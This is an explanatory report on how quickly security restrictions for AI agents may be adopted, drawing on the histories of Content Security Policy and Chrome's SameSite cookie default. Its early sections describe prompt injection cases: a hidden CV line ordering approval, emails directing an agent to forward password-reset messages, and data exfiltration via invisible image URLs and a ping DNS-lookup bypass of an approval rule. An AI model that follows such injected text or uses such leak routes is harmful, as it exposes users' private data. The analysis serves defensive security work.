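# How quickly will security measures that cost functionality be adopted for AI agents?

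## What are restrictive safeguards for AI agents, and what counts as adopting them?

A restrictive safeguard is a security measure that removes, limits or interrupts something an AI agent could otherwise do. It might cut the agent off from the live web, stop it sending data out, or hold an action until a person approves it. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a browser, a command line or an email account. Training has made prompt injection attacks on agents rarer but has not eliminated them, so vendors and security specialists have turned to restrictions that hold even when the model goes wrong. These restrictions make agents less useful, and it is uncertain how quickly people will adopt them. Part of the uncertainty is about what counts as adoption, since a product can include a safeguard that hardly anyone turns on.

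### How text can take over an agent

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical task in which a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The model only produces text, some of which is a tool call, such as a mailbox search. Ordinary software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the model's context, which is all the text the model has to work from. The model then produces the next call, and the loop continues until the task is done. A conventional program has separate inputs for separate kinds of data. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent keeps the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool results in a single context, with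 only textual markers between them.

In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this arrangement by placing instructions in content the agent will read, so that the agent acts on the attacker's behalf. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter whose system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model can't reliably separate the recruiter's words from the candidate's because it has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. It only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the tokens before it.

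Programmers have solved a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website and the database runs them. They use parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the user's input goes in. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that this doesn't work for natural language, which lacks the kind of grammar that lets a SQL parser tell code from data. Developers also can't train an agent to ignore every instruction it comes across, because some are useful. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarising an entry in a software project's issue list, finds that the entry depends on another one, and reads both. Tool documentation is also a set of instructions from outside. Whether a new instruction is useful or hostile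 depends on where it came from and how far it changes the task, and an agent has little reliable information about where it came from.

Training has nonetheless achieved a lot. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reported July 2026 benchmark figures for two models. Against Claude Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with fifteen. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 test scenarios. Willison (2026), a programmer who has followed the problem since naming it in 2022, described a public challenge in which all 6,000 emailed attempts to extract a secret from one agent failed.

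Willison still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage. If the 0.2% rate held outside the test, an attacker who sent one message to each of 10,000 such agents would succeed about 20 times. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process instructions and data through the same internal representations without an enforced separation. The proof applies only to that design. In *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026), small models trained with separate input streams resisted injection better than single-stream versions on nearly every test. For single-stream models, though, a guarantee has to come from software outside the model that refuses certain actions whatever the model produces.

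### Three conditions for stealing data

Suppose an agent can read a user's email and send replies. An attacker sends the user an email with a hidden request to find recent password-reset emails and forward them to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the agent reads the attacker's email, takes the request as part of its job and forwards the password-reset emails. Attackers have started to try similar attacks. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people they help.

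*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three things an attacker needs at once to steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes ways to restrict an email agent in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). Each protects the user by removing something the user probably wanted. The agent could process mail only from trusted senders, but then it couldn't help with a first enquiry from a new customer. It could see only part of the inbox, but then it couldn't find the old message the user half remembers. Or it could write only to approved recipients, but then it couldn't reply to strangers.

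An agent can also leak data without sending a message. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which injected instructions made the app display an invisible image from the attacker's server. The image's web address contained the user's conversation, so requesting the image delivered the text. A serious attempt to prevent such leaks therefore removes features that look harmless. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes a ChatGPT setting of the same name that limits images and restricts browsing to cached copies of pages, because a live request could carry data out.

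Blocking an agent's outbound connections doesn't stop injected instructions from reaching it. OpenAI warns on the same page that hidden instructions in a cached page or an uploaded file can still affect the accuracy of an answer. An agent with no outbound connection could also delete files or change records. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security firm Sophos, therefore cites a broader rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent should have at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the power to change things externally.

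### What the restrictions cost

The most obvious drawback of restrictive safeguards is lost abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* notes that the setting removes agent mode, deep research, and live browsing. Someone who bought the product to do research on the web would lose most of what they paid for. McKerchar has seen company pilots fail because the agents were too constrained to accomplish anything. Researchers can measure how many tasks a given safeguard prevents by comparing what the agent completes with and without it when nobody is attacking.

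A permission prompt lets the agent keep an ability but interrupts the user to approve an action before the agent performs it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked by default before running commands or changing files. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic acknowledged that this made users click a lot and then led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

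A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach, so users don't have to click to approve as many actions. Anthropic calls sandboxing high-maintenance because each new capability needs its own configuration. A list of permitted network destinations also takes work to set up, and someone has to add an entry for every new service an agent needs. In a company with many agents, this becomes ongoing work for the security team.

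The extra computing and delay that safeguards add vary widely between designs. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, turns the user's request into a restricted program and tracks where every piece of data came from, so that untrusted text can't redirect the plan. Narisetty and colleagues list its reported token use as 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SOPGuard, which is built to stop an agent carrying data from one website to another and added only about 2% to 6% to running time. But SOPGuard also halts and asks the user whenever data is about to cross between sites, and these interruptions can be a real burden even when the added running time is small.

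Vendors can trade one of these drawbacks for another, and different drawbacks tend to affect different people. Users notice missing features and prompts within minutes. Administrators do the set-up work, and whoever pays for the model pays for the extra computing. A vendor's choice of safeguard therefore partly determines who will complain.

### Four levels of adoption

"Adopted" can mean at least four things, each more demanding than the one before.

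| Level | What is true of the safeguard | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Offered | It exists in the product | Product documentation |
| Switched on | It is active, by default or by choice | Data on users' settings |
| Enforced | It blocks violations | Records of actions it stopped |
| Effective | It stops the attack it is meant for | Tests by attackers who know it is there |

A safeguard's default setting, which applies unless someone changes it, often decides whether the safeguard gets from the first level to the second. In 2026 McKerchar found that most agent products shipped with some kind of sandbox, but that most of those products had it off by default. Adoption of sandboxing would therefore look fast if measured by products, but probably much slower if measured by protected users, which requires settings data that vendors seldom publish.

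A safeguard can also be on without blocking anything. McKerchar recommends that companies start with tool-permission rules in a log-only mode, which records violations but lets them through. This is a sensible way to find out what a rule would break before enforcing it. But companies can easily stay in this mode, and researchers who asked only whether they "use" such rules would not learn whether the rules block anything.

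An enforced safeguard can still be ineffective, and this is harder to see from outside. Claude Code once required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it exempted `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an attacker used the exemption. `ping` has to look up a computer's name before contacting it, so injected instructions put stolen secrets inside the name, and the lookup sent them to the attacker without breaking the approval rule. Permission prompts also depend on users reading them carefully. In August 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that users approve 97% of prompts. Most of those commands were likely routine, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but it suggests that approval can become a habit.

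A defence's measured effectiveness also depends on whether the attacks are designed to beat it. Narisetty and colleagues recount an earlier study of twelve defences, most of them published with attack success rates near zero against fixed sets of attacks. When attackers tailored their attempts to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Those defences acted on the model or its text, whereas Progent, which Narisetty and colleagues tested themselves, checks each tool call against fixed rules outside the model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The test used only one small model and one attack template, so it is weak evidence that hard restrictions hold up better against informed attackers, though the result is in the expected direction.

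Lockdown Mode disables tools outright, so switching it on also enforces it. But OpenAI says in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* that most users don't need it. A forecast that restrictive safeguards will spread within a year could therefore already be right about which safeguards are offered but badly wrong about how many people they protect.

### Why the web is a fair comparison

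A browser fetches pages from websites and displays them. With each page, the site sends headers, lines of information that the user doesn't see and that tell the browser how to treat the page. Pages can contain scripts, small programs that the browser runs. Sites also store cookies in the browser, short pieces of data that the browser sends back with later requests. Sites commonly use cookies to recognise users who have logged in. Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one site from reading another site's data.

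Cross-site scripting defeats that separation. An attacker posts a message containing a script on a discussion board, the board includes the message in its page, and each reader's browser runs the script as though it came from the board. The script can then read what the reader sees there and send it elsewhere. The CERT Coordination Center (2000), a security response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a warning about the flaw when it had no reports yet of malicious exploitation. It told users that the strongest protection was to turn scripts off, though this meant "disabling functionality that is important to them". Microsoft's *Information on Cross-Site Scripting Security Vulnerability* (2000), published the same day, attributed the problem to common coding practices rather than a defect in any one product, so no single company could patch it.

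AI agents present a closely similar problem. In both cases, untrusted content runs, or steers something that runs, alongside private data, and the most reliable protection removes a feature people already depend on. The timing may also be similar. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010, after databases had become central to many websites, and better defaults followed a decade of security compromises. He fears a repeat as companies build language models into most applications. The comparison is weaker on one point that affects the speed of adoption. A site's owner decides which scripts belong on a page and can, in principle, list them. This made possible Content Security Policy (CSP), a header that a site uses to tell the browser which scripts and other content may load. An agent's user often can't say in advance which instructions and tools a task will need.

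## How quickly did websites adopt a defence that broke their own pages?

About a fifth of popular websites had a Content Security Policy (CSP) in June 2026, fourteen years after browsers began to support it widely, and most of those policies probably did little to stop injected scripts. CSP is a useful precedent for agents because browser makers built the mechanism but each site had to write its own policy, and a policy strict enough to stop an attack usually broke part of the page.

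### How a policy blocks the attacker and the site

Suppose a recipe site lets readers comment, and an attacker posts a comment with a script in it. The site sends this header and page:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self'

<script src="/menu.js"></script>
<script>showMenu()</script>
<button onclick="printRecipe()">Print</button>
<p>Lovely cake! <script>stealCookies()</script></p>
```

With the header set, the browser runs only scripts that it loads as separate files from the site's own server, such as `menu.js`. It blocks the attacker's `stealCookies()` because that is an inline script, meaning that its code sits in the page itself. But the site's developers wrote `showMenu()` inline too, and the browser can't distinguish their code from the attacker's, so it blocks both. It also blocks the code attached to the Print button, a kind of inline script called an event handler. The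 attack fails, but the menu never appears and the button does nothing.

The developers can repair the page by moving their inline code into files, which may take a lot of rewriting on an old site. Or they can add the keyword `unsafe-inline` to the header, which lets all inline scripts run again, including the attacker's. Since 2014 they have also been able to approve individual inline scripts with a nonce or a hash. A nonce is a random value, which an attacker can't guess, that the server generates for each page load and puts in both the header and the site's own script tags. A hash is a short fingerprint of a script's exact text, so the developers must update it whenever they edit the script. Nonces don't work on event handlers, so the developers would still have to rewrite the Print button.

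Two later additions extend the defence. The keyword `strict-dynamic` lets a script with a valid nonce or hash load other scripts, which helps with advertising code that pulls in more code from elsewhere. Trusted Types covers attacks in which the site's own script inserts an attacker's text into the page as code. It makes the browser reject plain text at the points where that could happen.

### The adoption curve

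Helme (2026), a security researcher whose company sells CSP reporting tools, has crawled the front pages of the million most popular sites for over a decade. Between August 2015 and March 2020, the number with a CSP rose 38-fold, doubling about every ten and a half months. Since then, doubling has taken nearly four years.

| Crawl | Sites with a CSP | Doubling time since previous crawl | Sites added per year |
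|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | 1,365 | | |
| March 2020 | 51,986 | 10.5 months | 11,000 |
| June 2022 | 79,549 | 44 months | 12,300 |
| June 2026 | 170,057 | 44 months | 22,600 |

In June 2026, 20.8% of the 819,002 sites that responded had a policy. Someone extending the early trend in March 2020 would have expected all million sites to have one by the end of 2023. Early figures for a new agent safeguard could mislead in the same way, because it is easy to double a very small number. But adoption of CSP hasn't stalled, since more sites now add a policy each year than in the period of fast doubling. Half of the responding sites will have a policy by early 2031 if the number keeps doubling every 44 months, or by about 2037 if it grows by a constant 22,600 sites a year.

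A second crawl found similar results. The Web Almanac's *Security* chapter for 2025, part of a yearly report that covers many more sites than Helme's list, found a CSP on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% in 2024. At that rate, the share would double in about four years. The previous edition gave 12% for 2021 and 15% for 2022, so the share has grown steadily since 2021.

### From having a policy to being protected

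A site's CSP may be very weak. Helme also counted what the policies contained, and only a small share of all the sites that responded used the stronger features.

| The policy contains | Sites | Share of policies | Share of all responding sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything at all | 170,057 | 100% | 20.8% |
| `unsafe-inline` | 79,464 | 46.8% | 9.7% |
| A nonce | 41,936 | 24.7% | 5.1% |
| `strict-dynamic` | 2,774 | 1.6% | 0.34% |
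| Trusted Types | 318 | 0.2% | 0.04% |

The `unsafe-inline` figure overstates the damage, because browsers that understand nonces and hashes ignore the keyword in policies that contain either. Careful developers include it so that their scripts still run in very old browsers. If every policy with a nonce also had `unsafe-inline`, the keyword would take effect on only 37,528 sites. It therefore undermines between 22% and 47% of policies, or perhaps slightly fewer than 22% if many policies without nonces use hashes.

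The 2024 Web Almanac gives a much higher figure for the same keyword, 92%, but the two figures have different denominators. Helme divided by all policies, including those with no rules about scripts. The Web Almanac describes its 92% as a share of websites with a CSP, but it found `script-src`, the main rule for scripts, in only 15% to 17% of policies, so the 92% must be a share of the policies that contain that rule. Helme also seems to have counted the keyword wherever it appeared, and some policies use it only to permit inline styling, which is less dangerous. Both figures can be right, because most sites with a CSP don't try to control scripts, and nearly all the sites that do try include the keyword.

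Most of them use CSP for something easier instead. In 2025, the most common policy on mobile pages, at 23% of all CSP headers, was a single instruction to load everything over encrypted connections. Another popular instruction stops other sites from displaying the page inside their own, which prevents attackers from tricking users into clicking hidden buttons. Both are worthwhile, but neither stops an injected script, so much of CSP's growth comes from sites using it for something other than its original purpose.

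One policy in the Web Almanac data is a reason to be cautious about crawl figures in general. A Trusted Types policy with an Android-related reporting address made up 12% of mobile CSP headers, and the chapter has no explanation for it. It seems unlikely that so many site owners independently chose an identical policy. Helme, by contrast, found Trusted Types on only 318 sites.

The best estimate of how many sites CSP really protected comes from *Complex Security Policy?* (Roth, Barron and colleagues, 2020), which used the Internet Archive to reconstruct the policies of 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018. By the end, 1,032 sites enforced a CSP and 421 of those tried to restrict scripts, but about 90% of those 421 policies were trivially insecure. Only 40 sites, or 0.4% of the sample, had a policy without the obvious holes, and 16 of those were adult sites that had introduced identical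 lists of permitted sources a week or two apart. The share is probably higher now, given how many policies have nonces, but nobody has repeated the study on current data.

### Why strict policies were hard to write

A developer who wants a strict policy first has to find out what the site loads. CSP has a report-only mode for this, in which the browser blocks nothing but reports to the site what the policy would have blocked. Weissbacher, Lauinger and Robertson, in *Why Is CSP Failing?* (2014), tried it on four sites and collected over ten million reports. They started with a policy that forbade everything and planned to permit whatever the reports showed the sites needed.

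The reports listed many resources that the sites had never loaded. On the busiest site, they would have produced a policy with 1,113 entries, of which 22 were legitimate. Most of the rest seemed to come from visitors' browser extensions, which add their own scripts and images to pages, and at least one mobile provider had apparently inserted an image. Weissbacher and colleagues couldn't identify the legitimate entries by how often they appeared, because an unwanted price-comparison script generated more than 22,000 reports while the site's own progress meter generated 9,000. Waiting longer didn't help either. On one site, it took about two weeks for every legitimate resource to appear, and new false entries kept arriving throughout.

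Advertising made some sites even less predictable. Weissbacher and colleagues crawled the BBC's site five times and found that each return visit required between 13 and 61 new policy entries, mostly for adverts. CNN showed a similar amount of advertising but needed only one to four new entries per visit, because it loaded adverts in separate frames that the main page's policy didn't cover. CNN could have adopted a strict policy without major changes, but the BBC would have had to rebuild how it displayed adverts.

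Many sites therefore never went beyond a trial in report-only mode. Roth and colleagues found 449 sites that had tested restrictions on content this way. Just over half never enforced a policy of any kind (the paper gives both 233 and 251), and only 130 (29%) went on to enforce restrictions on content. This is a discouraging precedent for the log-only trials that McKerchar recommends for agents' tool permissions. Some of the sites that stopped had learned that enforcement would break their pages, but their users were no safer.

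Airbnb kept going despite repeated setbacks. It began testing in November 2014 with a list of 17 permitted script sources. It enforced a policy in May 2015, switched it off eight days later, and brought it back that month in a form that allowed scripts from any encrypted site, which made it useless against an attacker with a web server. Over the next two and a half years it changed the policy 222 times, each time only to update the hashes of its own scripts. A stricter version went live in January 2018 and lasted three days. Airbnb finally enforced a limited list in March 2018, more than three years after its first test. Seventy-nine other sites dropped CSP after using it for at least a year.

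Even a carefully maintained list of permitted hosts could fail. In 2016 Lukas Weichselbaum and other Google engineers published an influential analysis of how insecure such lists were. Some permitted hosts offer JSONP, an old way of sharing data between sites by returning it as a script, and an attacker can sometimes put code in the request that the host then sends back. The engineers proposed `strict-dynamic` so that sites could rely on nonces and stop listing hosts. Roth and colleagues found that 50 of the 373 sites that listed permitted domains included at least one that had expired, contained a typing error, or pointed to a private network address that an attacker on the same network could imitate.

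Old code was a bigger obstacle than the lists. Of 467 sites that never got rid of insecure settings, 68% had event handlers on their front pages, and they couldn't remove `unsafe-inline` without rewriting those handlers. The real share was probably higher, because the study didn't check other pages. Few of the sites with strict policies had handlers to begin with, and those that did used them for one purpose that was easy to change. The sites that succeeded may have had the least to fix, so their success is weak evidence of what the others could have managed with more effort.

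For *12 Angry Developers* (2021), Roth, Gröber and colleagues interviewed 12 developers with CSP experience and watched them write a policy for a small application. Ten cited time or money as a reason for weak or missing policies, and half said that security was often a secondary goal during development. The coding task also exposed gaps in their knowledge. Ten approved an outside provider's entire domain, and none used a nonce for outside scripts, which the researchers considered the easiest and safest solution. Several had followed online guides that recommended weaker methods. The sample was too small and too concentrated in Germany to show how common each problem is, but an average developer would probably have struggled more, since all 12 already knew CSP.

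### Headers that broke little, and headers that someone else set

Other security headers spread faster than CSP when they were less likely to break a page. Referrer-Policy, for example, controls how much a site learns about the page a visitor came from. It was on 70,928 sites in June 2022, slightly fewer than CSP, and on 229,130 by June 2026. Its use more than tripled in that time, while CSP's doubled. Helme describes it as easy to deploy and safe, and notes that web frameworks and hosting networks increasingly set it by default. The effects of safety and defaults are hard to separate, because a company will only set a header for all its customers if it is confident that few will complain.

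When a header breaks nothing, sites can keep sending it even after it stops being useful. Helme found that 163,114 sites, almost as many as send a CSP, still send X-XSS-Protection, which controlled a browser feature that no longer exists.

A small experiment suggests that site owners act quickly when the change is easy. In June 2019 Roth and colleagues emailed 2,699 sites that relied on an older header to control which other sites could display their pages. They explained that CSP could do this better with one instruction and no rules about scripts. Most of the emails bounced, but the number of sites in the sample using the instruction still rose from 511 to 554 within eight days, and the researchers attributed most of the increase to their message. Several owners hadn't known about the option, and 24 had dismissed CSP as too complex because of their experience with script rules. Lack of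 information seems to explain part of the slow uptake of CSP's easy features. It explains less of the slow uptake of the hard ones, where people knew what to do but found it too much work.

Defaults mattered from the beginning. In March 2014 Weissbacher and colleagues found about 850 sites with a CSP among the top million. Of these, 417 were running the database tool phpMyAdmin and 170 were running the file-sharing software ownCloud, both of which came with a policy switched on. So roughly 69% of the early adopters may never have made a decision about CSP. phpMyAdmin's policy allowed inline scripts, so it did little against injection, but it still stopped images from loading in versions that users had modified. Users who reported this were usually advised to turn CSP off.

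Companies that build and host whole sites for their customers can achieve higher adoption. The Web Almanac found a CSP on 96% of sites made with GoDaddy's website builder, and the 2024 edition found one on 99.9% of sites made with Google Sites. These companies write most of the code on their customers' pages, so they know what a policy has to permit and can fix whatever it breaks. Developers of software that customers install themselves can't force anyone to update, and the 2024 Web Almanac notes that sites running such software may go a long time without any change in their security features.

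Cloudflare, a network that sits between websites and their visitors, handles traffic for 44% of the sites that answered Helme's crawl, so it can change many sites at once. When it switched on a header called Report-To, which tells browsers where to send error reports, the number of sites with that header rose from around 12,000 in 2020 to 289,021 in 2026, and 97% of them pointed to Cloudflare. But error reports don't change how a page works. A host that added a strict script policy to every customer's pages would break many of them, because it didn't write the pages and can't know which scripts they need. Similarly, companies that offer agents can easily add logging for everyone, but to cut off network access for everyone, they would need to know what each customer's agent has to reach.

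### Who pays when a page breaks

A site loses sales the same day if a strict policy blocks its payment form. If a weak policy lets an attacker take over a customer's account, much of the harm falls on the customer, and the site may never find out. Security engineers at three large sites told Weissbacher and colleagues that an unusable site could hurt a business more than an occasional injection attack. That may well be true for the company, but its calculation leaves out most of what its users lose, so a weak policy isn't necessarily best for everyone.

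*The Economics of Information Security* (2006), by Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, argues that systems often fail because the people who could protect them don't bear the full consequences of failure. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (2006), by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, describes a different obstacle. Some security technologies are worth little to the first adopters because they only work once many others have adopted them. CSP mostly avoided that problem. By 2014 almost every major browser supported it, so a site could protect most of its visitors without waiting for any other site. The burden on each site is therefore a more convincing explanation for the slow uptake.

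Companies that supply scripts to other sites have even less incentive to change their code. If an advertising company's code needs `unsafe-inline`, every site that uses it has to weaken its policy, but the company loses nothing. Sebastian Roth, who led both studies published under his name, told CISPA, the German research centre where he worked, that outside providers often had no interest in spending time on the necessary changes. A site can then switch providers or accept a weaker policy, which is usually easier.

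If costs and incentives are the main problem, companies that pay for their own security flaws should make more effort to fix them. Google, which pays outside researchers who report vulnerabilities, fits this prediction. According to *What ten years of CSP data says about reporting* (Report URI, 2026), the share of Google's payouts going to cross-site scripting flaws fell from 30% in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023 as it adopted CSP. This evidence is suggestive at best. Report URI is Helme's company and sells CSP tools, Google may have made other improvements at the same time, and the share could also have fallen because Google paid more for other kinds of flaw. Google also has far more engineers than most sites, so its success could reflect resources as much as incentives.

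Site owners' own views suggest that the difficulty of making sites work with CSP held back adoption more than doubts about its value. Roth and colleagues surveyed operators who had replied to their emails. Of the 31 who already knew about CSP, 29 thought it could make their site more resistant to injected scripts, but only two said their site would work with a reasonably secure policy straight away. The sample was small and probably more interested in security than most site owners. If even these operators mostly had sites that weren't ready for such a policy, persuading the rest that CSP works would not have been enough.

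Someone who turns off live browsing in their own AI agent both loses the feature and gains the protection, so they have more reason than a website to weigh the two fairly. But they feel the loss every day and may never notice an attack that the restriction prevented. The company selling the agent is in a position closer to the website's, because it risks losing customers to a less restricted competitor, while its users suffer much of the harm if their data leaks.

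## What happened when browser makers changed the default?

A browser maker can change what the browser does when a site gives no instruction, which protects sites whose owners never do anything. Google did this with cookies in 2020. It began enforcing a new rule for ordinary Chrome users in February and was aiming to cover all of them by August, whereas CSP took fourteen years to reach a fifth of popular sites. Those dates make the change look a little quicker and easier than it was. Google had spent nine months preparing and suspended the rule for three months partway through, and Firefox and Safari each tried the same change and reversed it. Google also planned to remove third-party cookies, a more ambitious change, but gave up after more than five years.

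### A safer default for cookies

A browser normally attaches a site's cookies to every request it sends to that site, including requests that other sites trigger. Suppose someone logs in to their bank and then opens an attacker's page, which contains a hidden form for transferring money from their account. A script submits the form, the browser attaches the bank's login cookie, and the request looks like one the customer made. Security engineers call this attack cross-site request forgery.

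The SameSite attribute, which dates from 2016, lets a site limit when browsers send its cookies. *SameSite Cookies* (Calvano, 2020) explains the attribute's three values, which differ in how browsers handle cookies on requests that start on another site.

| Value | User follows a link | Other site submits a form | Other site embeds an image or frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| `None` | Cookie sent | Cookie sent | Cookie sent |
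| `Lax` | Cookie sent | Cookie withheld | Cookie withheld |
| `Strict` | Cookie withheld | Cookie withheld | Cookie withheld |

Browsers treated a cookie with no SameSite value as `None`, so sites were open to the attack unless they acted. In October 2019, only 0.5% of the cookies that Chrome handled were set to `Lax`, according to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Google had announced in May 2019 that Chrome would start treating cookies with no SameSite value as `Lax`. A site that needed a cookie to work across sites could keep the old behaviour by labelling it `SameSite=None; Secure`, where `Secure` restricts the cookie to encrypted connections.

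For most sites this was harmless, but it could break logins that passed through another company's page. In July 2019 a Microsoft engineer described how it broke many sites that used Microsoft's login service:

1. The site sets a cookie containing a random token, with no SameSite value, and sends the user to Microsoft's login page with a copy of the token.
2. The user logs in, and Microsoft's page returns them to the site by submitting a form that includes the token.
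3. Chrome treats the cookie as `Lax` and withholds it, because the form came from another site.
4. The site can't find a cookie to match the token, assumes the login failed, and sends the user back to Microsoft.

The user is caught in a loop and gets no explanation. The cookie was itself a defence against forged requests. Microsoft couldn't fix the problem centrally because the cookie belonged to each customer's site, so each customer had to relabel it.

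Payments can fail for a similar reason, since many shops send the customer to a payment company and rely on the session still working when the customer returns. Page (2021), in *Cookies set with SameSite=Lax are not sent during redirects in Safari*, described a shop whose checkout broke because its cookie was missing when the customer returned from Stripe. A fault in Safari's handling of `Lax` caused that failure, rather than a new default, but a new default that blocks a needed cookie causes the same problem.

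Chromium responded to Microsoft by adding an exemption. For the first two minutes after a site set an unlabelled cookie, Chrome would still send it when a form on another site took the user to the site that had set it. A commenter on the project's mailing list objected that two minutes might not be enough for someone who had to fetch a security key from another computer. The exemption also left a gap for attackers, which became an argument against the whole change when Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, considered adopting the change.

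### How Chrome's engineers estimated the damage

In December 2019, Chrome's anonymous counts of feature use showed that about 52% of page visits involved at least one unlabelled cookie that the new rule would block. A page can lose a cookie without the user noticing, so this did not mean that 52% of visits would break. Of the requests that would lose cookies, 79% went to sites the user had no history of interacting with, and fewer than 3% went to sites they used heavily.

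The engineers therefore also tested sites by hand. They found that none of the 200 most popular sites broke. They then started on 1,000 sites with many page views involving the affected cookies, and fewer than 15 of the first 400 or so broke. In one large crawl, 25 sites accounted for roughly half of the third-party cookies, so it was also worthwhile to contact sites individually. The Chromium team reached more than 80 of the 100 sites that sent the most non-compliant cookies and confirmed that they knew about the change.

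The engineers also ran a trial on half the users of Chrome's test versions. They couldn't observe broken logins directly, so they looked for signs of frustration, such as users reloading pages, clearing their cookies or retyping passwords. None of these changed significantly. However, page loads fell by 3%, and the longest chains of redirects grew slightly, as login loops would cause them to. Although 3% of Chrome's page loads is a large number of pages, Chromium described this as "a very modest amount of breakage", and the hand tests supported that reading.

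From September 2019, Chrome also warned developers by displaying a message in its developer tools whenever a page used a cookie that the new rule would block. This was similar to CSP's report-only mode, but it only helped people who opened the tools and read the message. Calvano wrote that the change seemed to catch many by surprise in February 2020 despite almost a year of notice. In June 2020, 32.9% of third-party cookies on the home pages in a large crawl had a SameSite value, up from 21.4% the previous August. Some companies had tried to comply but made a mistake. Calvano found 1,749 third-party domains that had set `None` without the required `Secure`, including an advertising company that had done so on 26,174 websites.

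Chrome's warning gave sites a date on which someone else would start blocking, which a site's own report-only trial usually lacks. DMARC, which lets domain owners ask mail providers to reject forged emails, has a monitoring mode that rejects nothing and sets no such date. In Helme's 2026 crawl, 51% of the 398,597 sites with a DMARC policy were still in that mode.

### Rollout, retreat and a second attempt

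Google released Chrome 80 on 4 February 2020 with the new rule inactive, and began activating it for a small share of users in the week of 17 February. In a staged rollout like this, the code is already on everyone's computer, and the company raises the share of users who get the new behaviour while watching for complaints. Google engineer Michael Kleber said the company handles all dangerous changes this way, in a tweet reported by Digiday's *The Rundown*. Google increased the share again on 2 and 9 March, according to Chromium's *SameSite Updates*. On 3 April, it turned the rule off for all ordinary users.

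Google publicly attributed the rollback to the pandemic. Schuh (2020), in *Temporarily rolling back SameSite Cookie Changes*, wrote that most sites were ready but that Google wanted banking, online groceries, government services and healthcare to stay stable. In a message between browser engineers the next month, Veditz (2020), of Mozilla, quoted Google's Mike West as saying that the rule had reached about 50% of ordinary users and that Google had withdrawn it because of "unexpected breakage at a particularly bad time". The two accounts are compatible. Browser makers were generally cautious that spring, and The Daily Swig reported that Mozilla, Google and Microsoft had also postponed dropping old versions of web encryption. But West's account suggests that months of counting, hand tests and trials had missed some problems that only appeared among ordinary users.

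Google started again on 14 July and, on 11 August, set the target to 100% of users. This time it didn't reverse the change, even though about two-thirds of third-party cookies had been unlabelled in June, so the share of labelled cookies was evidently a poor guide to how much would break. Companies that needed longer could keep the old behaviour on the computers they managed by using a policy setting, which Chromium promised to support until at least July 2021. Apps that display web pages on Android got the new rule only when their developers updated them for Android 12.

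In Helme's 2026 crawl, 44% of the sites that set a cookie still didn't use the SameSite attribute at all. Chrome's default gives their users some protection anyway.

### Firefox and Safari turned back

Mozilla planned to follow once Chrome's rollout neared 100%. It had been testing the default since early 2020, and about half of Firefox's Beta users had it by that summer. The tests broke a number of sites, including Gov.uk, the British government's main website (ITPro, *Gov.uk site among those broken by Firefox cookie changes*). Mozilla contacted the owners of the broken sites it knew about but said the web was too big to fix that way. Some companies wouldn't help with faults that appeared only in a test version. Salesforce, for example, closed Mozilla's ticket because it supported only the regular release of Firefox.

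In January 2022 Mozilla turned on the new default for ordinary users in Firefox 96, and had to undo it almost immediately. Replies to t.matsuu's *Remove SameSite cookie related experimental features from about:preferences*, an entry in Mozilla's public bug tracker, mention failures on banking and university teaching sites that hadn't surfaced among the smaller group of Beta users. An engineer replying to another entry, baku's *Enable cookie sameSite schemeful*, recalled a "crash and burn" that forced an unscheduled release. The engineer attributed most of the trouble to Firefox's own bugs. But some sites had also adapted only for Chrome users, and still sent Firefox users the old, unlabelled cookies.

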